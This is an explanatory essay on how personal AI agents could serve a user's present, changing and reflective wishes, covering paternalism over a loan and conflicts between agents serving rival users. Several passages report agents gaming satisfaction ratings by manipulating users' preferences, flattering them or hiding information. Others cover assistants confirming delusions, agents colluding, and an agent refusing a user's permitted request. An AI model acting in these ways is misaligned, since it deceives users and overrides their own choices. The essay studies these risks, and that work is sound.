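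If the agent asks Ana, she may not have a ranking yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people decide by judging the options against several distinct values, working out a trade-off between those values if they can, and then acting. Ana may never have had to weigh her parents against her career before. If so, she forms her preference while she talks it over, and if she talks it over with her agent, the agent will partly shape it.

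### When the agent changes what it measures

An agent trained to get high satisfaction ratings can earn them by giving users more of what they want, or by getting them to want what it already gives them. The second can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned good ratings, and some of that behaviour may have worked by changing the person who gave them. In another version of the story by Carroll and colleagues, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health earns better ratings than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

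Carroll and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which an agent acts repeatedly and a person scores each action. The person's scoring can change, including as a result of the agent's actions. In their main example, Bob at first scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen some, he believes them and scores being shown them at +100. Should the agent go by his initial, current or final preferences?

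If each action is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the agent loses 100 on the first round and gains 100 on every round after that. After three rounds it is 100 ahead, so it should convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for agents that can permanently change what someone wants. If the person's average satisfaction would be higher after the change than the best the agent could achieve without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

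Judging the agent by Bob's final preferences is even worse, because the agent has shaped those preferences. The agent would gain by converting him even if there were only one round. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A model can get high ratings by flattering people or hiding information, as well as by being right.

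An agent that follows Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the agent learned his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest it will try to win him back. Following initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An agent that followed his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

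Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the agent, but it still makes the poet unhappy, and it rules out help for people who want to change for the better. Another lets the agent look only one step ahead, which stops some long campaigns of persuasion but allows clickbait, which pleases people at first and loses their trust later. The most cautious standard permits an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to no action, so in Bob's case the agent could do nothing. All eight standards either allow influence the person might not want or can stop the agent from being very useful.

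They also find that the mathematics can't distinguish bad influence from good. If we replace the conspiracy theories with something worthwhile that Bob dislikes at first and later loves, such as difficult music, the numbers can stay the same, but the agent now looks like a good teacher. The examples are deliberately simple and prove only that each standard can fail, not that it often would. But the agent in them knows exactly what Bob wants at every moment and how he will change, so better data about him would not solve the problem.

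There is now some evidence that assistants change their users. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers altered the inner workings of a language model to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. One of their randomised trials assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the friendlier versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Yet users of the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They did not find their model more helpful, and the month of conversations did not measurably improve participants' psychological or social health.

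So a company that tested a friendlier and a less friendly model for a day would choose the friendlier one and overestimate how much people would like it a month later. Users of the friendlier versions also came to see the AI more as a friend than as a tool, and four weeks of use changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. The participants had short daily chats with an experimental version of an older model, whereas people would use a personal agent all day for years.

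In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or get them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In some conversations, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. In others, users sent personal messages the assistant had written and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

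Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation, which is the more worrying result for anyone who trains agents on ratings. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, and they acknowledge that some users may have a lasting wish to defer to an AI. But a thumbs-up can't show whether an assistant has respected someone's values or reshaped them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this objection to any agent whose only aim is to satisfy people's stated preferences.

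### Is there anything exact to copy?

Some people conclude that an agent can't copy a person's preferences exactly because no exact set exists. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Magnus Vinding argues that a brain holds far too little information to rank all the situations a person or their machine might face. We have rough preferences about a few simplified possibilities, but he thinks our brains contain no answer for the rest.

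Vinding adds that small experiences can reverse large judgements. In ethics, a few new arguments moved him from weighing happiness against suffering to giving priority to reducing suffering. Even a system with near-perfect knowledge of someone's brain today would therefore have to guess what they would prefer in an unfamiliar dilemma years from now. He compares this to predicting what you will want for dinner in twenty years, when the dishes contain ingredients that nobody has invented yet.

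The argument from limited information is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can rank any number of cases. Someone who cares only about price has a preference between any two flats, even ones nobody has built. But most people care about several things and have no fixed rule for trading them off, so Vinding's point about small experiences applies fully to them. His point also counts against an agent that tries to work out Ana's wishes far into the future, such as a twin that acts for her for years without asking.

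This objection counts for much less against an agent that renews Ana's parking permit, which doesn't need her views on every possible world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who share many of Vinding's doubts, think a single score can be good enough for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how they would trade price against quality in those tasks. They don't expect a score that works in one part of life to work in another. For anything beyond the task, the agent can track its uncertainty and ask her. Vinding accepts that we can give machines rough rules based on our rough values.

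This reply seems right to me but incomplete, because asking does not remove the earlier difficulties. Ana's answer may depend on how the agent words the question and on whether it asks on Monday or Tuesday. If she had no preference before, the agent can't check her answer against one. Her answer still matters because it is her decision. For choices like the one between Lisbon and her parents, the best an agent can do may be to make sure that she decides for herself, with decent information and without being pushed toward either option.

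### The standard of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose agent. People judge human assistants by how well they do the job, not by how exactly they satisfy their employer's every preference. The job comes with norms about when to act, when to ask and when to keep out of it. On this view, the agent still has to learn what Ana likes, but as part of being a good assistant to her.

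They suggest, for example, that a good assistant would not assume Ana wants the same things at work and at home. When she faced options she couldn't rank, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which was better. It would let her values grow and change without manipulating them, and it would take other people's values into account as well as hers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that chatbot companies already do something like this, though they often describe it differently. The raters who compare answers are mostly judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for an assistant, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. This gives developers a practical way to train for the role, whereas nobody knows how to write down everything Ana wants.

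The approach helps in cases where preferences gave no answer. An agent doesn't need to know whether the sceptical or the believing Bob is the real one to see that a good assistant wouldn't try to convert him. But somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation and what as teaching, and Carroll and colleagues' standards gave no way to make that distinction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no definitive list of norms and think society will have to agree on one, though people may disagree about it as much as they do about anything else.

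The norms also leave some everyday cases unclear. If Ana wants to cancel her class on Tuesday, a good assistant might remind her why she booked it, then cancel it if she still wants to. It is less clear what the assistant should do if she had told it on Monday not to let her cancel.

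## What would a person want on reflection, and may the agent act on it?

Ana's Monday plan and Tuesday excuse are both present wishes, and if she learned more and thought for longer, she might agree with neither. A *reflective wish* is what a person would want after that further learning and thought. *Idealisation* is the imagined process (more facts, more time, fewer errors) that turns present wishes into reflective ones. Nobody can observe a reflective wish, so an agent that acts on one is relying on a prediction about a hypothetical version of the person.

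### Where reflective wishes come from

People have wishes about their own wishes. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. Suppose Ana wants a cigarette but also wants to stay healthy. If she wants her desire for health to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls someone without such volitions a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which it is. If Ana still buys cigarettes, an agent that learned only from her shopping would treat her as a wanton and order more.

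But a desire isn't wiser just because it is about another desire. Ana may wish she didn't enjoy romance novels only because a snobbish colleague laughed at one.

In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person depends on the advice of a better-informed version of them. Suppose Ana-plus is a version of Ana with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of herself and her situation. Railton's test is what Ana-plus would want the ordinary Ana to want, not what she wants for herself (*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). Ana-plus doesn't need a doctor's appointment, since she already knows what is wrong with her, but she would want Ana to make one. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an informed self who has learned to enjoy fine wine but would not want their ordinary self to pay for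 it, because the ordinary self can't taste the difference.

A machine would need something closer to a procedure. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that an AI should model a person's mind and work out what that person would want after certain changes. (His full proposal combines the results for everyone on Earth.) Three of the changes apply to a single person:

- **They know more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B.
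- **They think faster.** Ana is looking for a quiet flat, but with another week to think she might realise that double glazing would make her present one quiet enough.
- **They are more the person they wish they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that person would be horrified by the plan.

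Yudkowsky also names three problems such a prediction can have. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If Ana would choose Lisbon in 55 out of 100 imagined years of reflection and her parents in the other 45, the spread is large. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would be annoyed if her agent answered her mother's messages and equally annoyed if it didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she would agree at once, as she would to taking the bus if she heard that her train wasn't running. At a medium distance she would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

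Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and doesn't say how to calculate them. He thinks an AI should stop and ask instead of guessing when spread and muddle are high. As distance and spread grow, he thinks it should discount predictions that someone would want a particular thing much faster than predictions that they would want to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this gives us little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake we have.

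### The argument for acting on them

We can put the case for an agent that serves reflective wishes as a series of premises:

1. If a request rests on a mistake, granting it may not give the person what they want.
2. A person who knew more and thought longer would make fewer mistakes about what to want.
3. There is a definite answer to what a given person would then want.
4. That answer has authority over the person as they are now.
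5. An agent can predict it well enough.
6. An agent that can predict it should act on it, even against the person's present wish.

Handing Fred an empty box clearly doesn't help him. But one of Yudkowsky's own explanations is that Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. As with most everyday corrections, an agent that knows why Fred is asking can serve the wish he already has without working out what a wiser Fred would want.

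*On the limits of idealized values* describes a case where knowledge would change what someone cares about. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about its happiness in that way. His mistake is about what to want, so we need the second premise to explain why the informed Alfred is right.

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that a common version of the theory can explain why a person's wishes should be corrected. A comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a post by Gwern Branwen, quotes his argument. We check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading set the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to check. Likewise, if things are good for Ana because she wants them, her wishes can't be wrong about what is good for her, so there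 seems to be no reason to correct them.

One possible reply is that Ana herself wants her wishes to be informed. Most people would be glad to learn that their puppy was a robot before paying for its operation. Yudkowsky similarly says that the extrapolation should use only the parts of a person that they would want it to use. This reply gives an agent a reason to correct Ana's wishes, but only as far as she wants correction. She may want a lot of it about pensions and none about romance novels.

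### Different routes to different answers

The same facts can lead one person to different conclusions if they learn them in a different order. Suppose Ana is undecided about moving to Lisbon. A friend's enthusiastic account would make her want to go, but she believes it only if she isn't already against moving. Her father's worries would turn her against it, but she takes them seriously only if she isn't already in favour. She therefore ends up agreeing with whichever of them she hears first.

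If Ana talks to her friend first, her attitude rises to 2 and stays there, because she then dismisses her father's worries. If she talks to her father first, she ends at −2. She hears the same things in both cases and makes no logical error, so there is no single answer to what she would want if she heard both.

Real people presumably aren't this stubborn, but a little stubbornness is enough to produce the effect. Oleg Trott's post *Alignment* suggests that an AI should do what its maker would have wanted after careful thought. One commenter on the post lists many objections of this kind, including that someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they come to trust it, and that there is no standard way to make a person more intelligent. Whoever designs the idealisation has to make these choices, and different ones could produce a different idealised Ana.

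Another commenter accepts all this but thinks it matters less than it seems, because if people would love many possible futures, an AI could pick any of them and the outcome would still be very good. That may be enough for an AI choosing a future for humanity, but it doesn't help Ana's agent much. If she would be happy either in Lisbon or near her parents, her reflective wish gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other, and the decision is still hers.

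A third suggests idealising the person only modestly, for example to someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long, guessing that the results are fairly stable at first and diverge later. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes the more elaborate remedy of simulating many versions of one person and letting some of them vote and trade with each other in a parliament. It adapts a parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right, in which delegates represent the rival theories. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, calls Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for handling several possible results. A parliament of Anas would prevent one unlucky route from settling everything. But if half of the imagined Anas ended at 2 and half at −2, the parliament would be deadlocked, and the agent should still ask her.

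### Can anyone know enough to compare two lives?

Railton's adviser has to know what each possible life would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. If Ana-plus experiences the possible lives one after another, each one affects how she experiences the next, so she can't know what a first love is like for someone who hasn't already lived a hundred lives. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will have a separate verdict formed during each life and no obvious way to combine them.

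Rosati (1995) raised a related problem about personality. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper illustrates it with someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". You can compare two flavours of ice cream without becoming a different person, but you can fully appreciate either of these lives only if you are already a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

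Norlin replies that Rosati shows a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin adds that the objection applies only to advisers with full information, not to one who knows everything a particular person can know. Branwen similarly suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake.

Yudkowsky questions whether the adviser has to share the feelings a person would have in each possible life. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count this as a reason to give him some. He would prefer it to judge possible lives by his present values, including his present concern for his future selves. This would rule out the heroin, but it would also stop a boy who thinks girls are boring from ever growing up, unless his present values include a willingness to change.

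These replies are enough for an agent helping Ana choose a flat, since it only has to know about the damp walls and tell her. But an agent that predicts what she would want "with a bit more information" has to decide how much more, and the answer may depend on that choice. A weekend in Lisbon might make Ana want to move there, a winter in an unheated flat might put her off, and three years might make her love the place.

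In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change both what people know and what they care about. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and they may value different things once they are one. An agent could report that most parents say they are glad they had children, but having children has changed those parents. Paul suggests choosing partly by whether you want to find out who you would become, which an agent can't settle by predicting how pleased you would be afterwards.

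### A stranger's advice

Rosati points out that even if we knew what a fully informed Ana would advise, the actual Ana might reply that this person is "not really her". Norlin compares such advice to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it. In a more serious example, Ana hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. The fully informed Ana has to feel what the friends feel to be fully informed, so she wants the actual Ana to stop. If the actual Ana has no such empathy, that wish may not move her at all.

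Shemmer adds that the informed self may not wish Ana well, even if the two are in some sense the same person. If the informed self wants a life of leisure for herself and hard work for Ana, we shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for Ana. We could require the informed self to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for someone.

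Rosati herself isn't sure how far the objection goes, since the adviser may have authority if she speaks to the concerns that made Ana want advice. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to another part of Rosati's argument, that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so can't address what kind of person to be. He thinks the theories can address this by counting a person's ideals among their motives. If Ana already wishes she were kinder, advice from a kinder version of her would reflect her own ideal rather than a stranger's.

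In another of Shemmer's cases, a person's informed self has converted to a religion, although the evidence permitted conversion without requiring it. The converted self thinks it would be good if the actual person converted too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the person to convert just because an informed self had. He requires that the informed self be able, at least in principle, to justify its advice to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. Even so, he concludes that the most defensible version of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary ideas of well-being.

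This requirement works better as a rule for agents than as a theory of the good. An agent that thinks it knows what Ana would want on reflection should be able to give her reasons that she, or a friend she trusts, could follow. The greater the distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, the less likely the agent is to manage this, and the less authority it should have.

There is also little reason to trust the prediction. An agent can check a guess about what Ana will say next week by waiting, but it can't check a guess about what she would want after ten years of study that she will never do. Researchers have scored digital twins against people's real answers, but nobody has the correct answer for Ana's reflective wish. A language model's account of that wish could sound thoughtful but only imitate how people write about wisdom.

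### The anchoring problem

People who try to improve themselves also change their minds about what counts as improvement. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes a hypothetical personalised adviser that models both who its user is and who they hope to become, then gives the advice it expects to narrow the gap. Suppose Ana said last year that she wanted to be a vegetarian. Now a generous host has cooked meat, and she asks her agent whether to eat it. The agent reminds her of her goal, and she replies that it doesn't describe who she wants to be.

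Lang calls the agent's difficulty the *anchoring problem*. If the agent keeps the values Ana started with ("drops anchor"), it may hold her to a goal she has outgrown. If it adopts whatever ideal she has today ("chases the horizon"), it will accept every excuse and give her none of the help she earlier asked for in keeping her resolution.

The agent has to work out why she disagrees. Its model may have been wrong from the beginning, she may have changed her mind, or she may still want to be a vegetarian and be denying it because the food smells good. If she says she *never* wanted to be a vegetarian, the model was probably wrong. If she says she *no longer* wants to be one, she has probably changed her mind, though she could say either of these as an excuse.

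Lang would have the agent start by supporting the view Ana endorses when she thinks it over, but that view isn't always the better one. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong, and an agent that held him to his considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the agent and the user question each other. The agent might ask Ana what she felt when it reminded her, and whether other goals had seemed too demanding before she achieved them. It would ask for more explanation of a sudden, large change than of a small one. It could not overrule her, but it could decline to update its model until she gave a reason. If the evidence stayed unclear, it would wait. This approach is sensible for people who like to argue, but it would be harder on people who know they have changed and can't say why. Lang leaves designs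 for users with little self-insight to future work.

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the two sides of such a conversation aren't equal. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz imagines a dispute in which the adviser tells the user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but its memory and analysis make its authority hard to resist.

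Lang accepts this in his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), but thinks overwhelming evidence *should* be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told you the same thing, or you found the pattern in your own diary, you would be right to take it seriously.

Lang's answer doesn't account for what the record can and can't show. If Ana chose vegetarian meals on 132 occasions, that is good evidence that she used to want to be vegetarian. But it can't show whether she changed her mind today or is only having a lapse, because even a real change of mind departs from past choices on the day it happens. The agent would learn more from what Ana did after earlier doubts. If she has renounced vegetarianism four times and returned to it within a week each time, this is probably another lapse.

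Queloz also worries that personalised advice turns injustices into private projects of self-improvement. If Ana can't pay her rent, her agent may coach her on budgeting when the problem is that everybody's rent has doubled. He proposes that designers put protection from domination first, allow the public to contest the norms these advisers follow, and recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised. Lang agrees with the first proposal and largely with the second. But he thinks an adviser that pressed political beliefs on a user who didn't hold them would no longer be personal, and that a user with political ideals could use a personal adviser to pursue them. On manipulation by outsiders, he says his design would take information only from the user, but he considers making companies build it that way a separate matter.

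### A loan that Ana may regret

Suppose Ana asks her agent to borrow €6,000 to buy a camper van. In the past three years she has bought a kayak, a loom and a telescope, and sold each within months. The agent predicts that she will regret the loan. It could obey, warn her, delay or refuse, and each option depends on a different assumption about *paternalism*, interfering with people's choices for their own good.

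An agent that obeys treats Ana's request as final. It avoids paternalism completely, but it may keep quiet about something she would want to know, such as a fee in the small print.

An agent that warns her assumes that she may have missed something but that the decision is hers. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, thought you could even seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was uncertain, as it is with the van, Mill thought you should only warn him.

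If the agent waits two days and then asks Ana again, it assumes she will judge better on Thursday than on Tuesday. This is mild paternalism if she can cancel the delay. If she can't, the delay may in practice be a refusal, because someone else can buy the van in the meantime.

An agent that refuses her request puts its own prediction above her judgment. She could still go to the bank herself, so a refusal is less controlling than blocking her account. But that difference shrinks as she runs more of her affairs through the agent.

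The effects depend on how likely she is to regret the loan. Suppose it is worth 5 to her if she doesn't regret it and −10 if she does. A warning stops her in half of the cases she would regret, and in a tenth of those she wouldn't. A delay stops her in 80 per cent and a tenth, but waiting always costs her 0.5. Her average utility would be:

| Chance of regret | Obey | Warn | Delay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
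| 5% | **4.25** | 4.03 | 3.68 | 0 |
| 15% | 2.75 | **3.08** | 3.03 | 0 |
| 40% | −1.00 | 0.70 | **1.40** | 0 |
| 70% | −5.50 | −2.15 | −0.55 | **0** |

The numbers are invented, but they show that each policy can be best, and that refusing is best only when regret is very likely (here, above about 62 per cent). Such a confident prediction could easily be wrong. The digital twins built by Park and colleagues predicted people's choices with real money no better than guessing the average did. If Ana's agent puts the chance of regret at 70 per cent when it is really 40, refusing lowers her average utility by 1.4 compared with delaying. The agent also won't discover its mistake, because Ana can't show it that she would have loved a van she didn't buy.

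The table also leaves out the value to Ana of making her own decisions. If being overruled in itself lowers her utility by more than 0.55, delay is better than refusal even at 70 per cent. Regret is also an imperfect measure of a bad choice, because people sometimes regret things they were right to try. An agent that minimised regret might steer Ana into an overly cautious life.

Yudkowsky's advice seems contradictory. He says people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because we are bad at it and too fond of meddling. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky also says a genie hasn't helped Fred if it explains why his wish would be fatal and then grants it when he insists. He adds that genies and humans need different precautions.

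Buying a camper van doesn't put Ana's life at risk, and her agent can't read her mind. For a loan like this, the agent's prediction seems to justify at most a warning or a short delay that she can cancel. A refusal would be easier to defend if she had asked for it in advance, though she might change her mind about that too.

### Tools for thinking it over

An agent can also help Ana reflect, so it has less need to predict what she would conclude. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes the dilemma behind such tools. People without help may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions and lose control of their lives, but accepting help may give that control to whoever designs their choices.

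*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes several tools. One is a coach that mostly listens, asks occasional questions and helps users separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. Another, called a "guardian angel", watches for actions that its user may seriously regret. Unlike Branwen's guardian angel, it isn't a copy of the user. Depending on how serious the danger seems, it might do nothing, show a small sign on the screen, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. If Ana wrote an angry email to her landlord at midnight, it could offer to hold the message until morning or suggest a calmer version. A third tool would prepare briefings on the options and trade-offs in a decision. For the van, a briefing might cover insurance, parking and how often owners use theirs.

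These tools would aim for choices that users endorse later, and Forethought suggests collecting ratings a few days afterwards as well as at the time. The later ratings would reveal an impulse purchase that pleased the user only briefly, but not a tool that had gradually persuaded its users to approve of its advice. Carroll and colleagues found this problem in other standards.

Forethought reports no trials of the designs it proposes. It thinks versions of all of them are technically feasible, but that a guardian angel would have to be very reliable before people would tolerate its interruptions. It also expects that some of the people who would gain most from a reflective coach would be the least willing to try one. Lang cites research in which people gave machines too much authority, and thinks the same could happen when machines make claims about users' own values. If Ana's agent tells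 her that she is a person who values security, she may believe it and start to live that way.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversations with an ordinary chatbot had no measurable benefit for people's psychological health, although the chatbot wasn't designed as a reflective coach. Sleeping on her email might help Ana as much as the suggested rewrite, so a fair test of such a coach would compare its users with people who simply waited two days before deciding, and would ask both groups about their decisions months later.

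## Why do agents that serve their users faithfully still conflict?

Even if Ana's and Ben's agents understood them perfectly, the landlord would still have only one flat to let. Unless Ana and Ben are willing to share it, at least one agent will fail to get its user the flat.

If two people's wishes can't both come true, agents that serve them perfectly will conflict too, even if neither agent is at fault. If Ana and Ben want the same flat, Ana's loyal agent will keep trying to win it for her, whereas a slightly disloyal one might end the dispute by letting Ben have it.

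*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) builds a research agenda around this gap. It calls the relationship between a person and their own machine "vertical", because the person's wishes take priority, and the relationship between several people whose wishes all count "horizontal". Successful work on the vertical relationship gives a user and an agent the same interests, but two users may remain as far apart as before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that aligning agents with different people won't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

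### Where the conflicts come from

Ana and Ben want the same flat, which they can't share. Each wants to be the one who lives there, so they want different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues contrast such rivals with teammates who win or lose a prize together and therefore want the same outcome. The same conflict arises over a job with one vacancy or the last appointment of the day.

People can also use up a resource they could have shared. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such user would do little harm, but a thousand would leave the restaurants fully booked and half empty. Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models managed a simulated fishing lake, common pasture or industrial pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the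 resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, and some of the failures may have come from poor planning rather than self-interest.

A city can build more flats when they are scarce, but rank is harder to share. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the same chess club and each wants to be its strongest player. Good coaching from their agents could improve both of them, but only one can come first.

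Some wishes are about how other people live. In the 1970s the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these *external preferences*, as opposed to personal preferences about one's own life. If Ben dislikes the smell of Ana's cooking in the stairwell, his preference is personal. If he wants her not to eat meat even when he would never notice, it is external, and a loyal agent might search her lease for a clause that forbids it. Dworkin thought a government that tries to satisfy people's preferences should leave the external ones out. If non-swimmers support a new pool because they admire athletes, he argued, counting their support gives each swimmer's wish extra weight. (Amartya Sen built a paradox about freedom on wishes of this kind.)

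Agents can fail to fulfil even compatible wishes if they coordinate poorly. Ana and her sister might both want one of them to visit their parents every weekend, but their agents could book the same weekend and leave the next one empty. Hammond and colleagues produced a failure like this with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the copies failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The researchers used old models and deliberately trained them on conflicting rules, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Agents that share a goal and can talk can easily avoid such failures, because neither has a reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the other can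 adapt.

Two people can have conflicting goals on one subject and compatible goals on another. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures conflict separately for each subject, as the probability that two randomly chosen people or machines have incompatible goals. Suppose five of ten neighbours want to keep the courtyard for children and the other five want it for parking. Whichever neighbour we pick first, five of the other nine want the opposite, so the probability is 5/9, or about 0.56. If only one of the ten wanted parking, it would be 0.2. A fuller version of the measure also accounts for how much each person cares. The measure doesn't show whether people with incompatible goals could still reach a compromise.

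Hammond and colleagues sort the ways in which groups of agents can fail by their goals and by whether we want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, like the two drivers.
- *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals.
- *Collusion* is cooperation that we don't want, as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

People can judge the same agreement differently depending on how it affects them. If Ana's and Ben's agents agree not to offer more than the advertised rent, Ana and Ben will call it cooperation, but the landlord will call it collusion.

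Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to cover the depletion of a shared resource as well as lawsuits and wars. In each case, another outcome would have made someone better off and no one worse off. Ana losing the flat to Ben isn't a conflict in this sense, because giving it to her would take it from him. But it is a conflict if both of them wasted money in the process.

### Three games between two agents

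The payoff tables below show the difference. Each cell gives Ana's average utility, then Ben's. Both value the quiet flat at 10 and having no flat at 0, but Ana's 10 isn't necessarily equal to Ben's.

Suppose the landlord accepts the first application he receives and tosses a coin if two arrive together. The two users are then in pure conflict, because whatever is better for one is worse for the other.

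| Pure conflict | Ben's agent applies tonight | Ben's agent applies tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent applies tonight** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| **Ana's agent applies tomorrow** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

A loyal agent applies tonight because that is better for its user whatever the other agent does. Each user then has an even chance, and the agents have wasted no effort, though they have nothing to negotiate about.

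Now suppose both agents apply at the same time and can add paid extras, such as a credit report and a professional video. The extras cost 3 units of utility whether or not the application succeeds, and an application with extras beats one without.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben's agent sends a plain application | Ben's agent adds extras |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent sends a plain application** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
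| **Ana's agent adds extras** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's application is plain, adding extras to Ana's raises her average from 5 to 7. If Ben's has extras, adding them to Ana's raises her average from 0 to 2. Ana's loyal agent therefore buys extras in either case, and Ben's does the same for him. Ana and Ben still have even chances, but each ends up with 2 instead of 5. In a *prisoner's dilemma* like this, each side's best choice makes both worse off than if both had chosen differently. A promise to send plain applications wouldn't help unless the agents could enforce it, because each could do better for its user by breaking it.

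The game of *chicken* takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. Suppose the landlord also has a noisy flat, worth 6 to each user, and asks the agents to settle who gets which. Each agent can insist on the quiet flat or offer to take either. If both offer to take either, the landlord tosses a coin. If both insist, he loses patience and lets both flats to other people.

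| Chicken | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent is flexible** | 8, 8 | 6, 10 |
| **Ana's agent insists** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

How Ana's agent can best serve her now depends on what Ben's agent will do. It should insist if it expects Ben's agent to be flexible, and be flexible if it expects Ben's agent to insist. It could also try to make Ben's agent give way, perhaps by showing it that Ana has locked her instructions and gone to bed. But if Ben has locked his instructions too, he and Ana will lose both flats.

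If neither agent can predict the other, the equilibrium is for each to insist a quarter of the time, because insisting and being flexible are then both worth 7.5 on average. Each user gets half a unit less on average than if both agents were flexible, and one time in sixteen both users get nothing.

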